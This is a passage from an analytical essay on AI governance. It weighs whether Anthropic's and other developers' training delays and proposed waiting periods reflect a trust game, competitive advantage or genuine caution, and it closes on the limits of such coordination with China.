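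The order of events only modestly supports the trust game, since the first delays followed safety problems. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew of its summer pause until most of the training had resumed, so that pause could not have reassured a rival. The November delay is the most likely to have been a response to growing trust, because it followed the endorsements rather than an accident. But Anthropic's stated test for extending the delay is whether it is satisfied with its own progress on safety and security by January, not whether others have slowed down.

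The waiting period fits a trust game better. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopted 14 for Anthropic, with the possibility of more later. A company that wanted to hold back but was unsure of its rivals might do the same, waiting a short time on its own and longer only once others had to do so too. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and the race.

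Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning while it called for a slower pace, which suggests a less flattering explanation for the call. A limit that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the leader in front. Amodei was open about this appeal, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A shared waiting period would also be easier for a rich company to endure than for a start-up that needs to sell its next model soon.

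But two facts fit this explanation poorly. Companies behind Anthropic also endorsed the proposal, although they may have hoped to preserve their own lead over smaller competitors. And Anthropic delayed its training before any rule required its rivals to do the same. A company that cared only about its lead would have lobbied for the rule and kept training until it took effect.

The motives are also hard to separate because a leader has honest reasons to be cautious. It stands to lose more in a catastrophe than a laggard does, and it loses less from a common rule than from waiting alone. Companies motivated by self-interest, fear or public spirit could all have signed the same proposals. Of the three accounts, the companies' conduct best fits a trust game that they have started to test but not solved, mainly because the delays were real but small and none depended on a binding agreement. The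 companies had reached the loosest version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, with embedded evaluators as a first step towards the auditor in the third version.

This progress among the companies helps least with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If American developers agreed perfectly among themselves, they could use that lead to work on safety, but after a few months any further delay would depend on Beijing. Amodei listed only two things the two governments had done so far, the incident hotline and encouragement to cooperate further.
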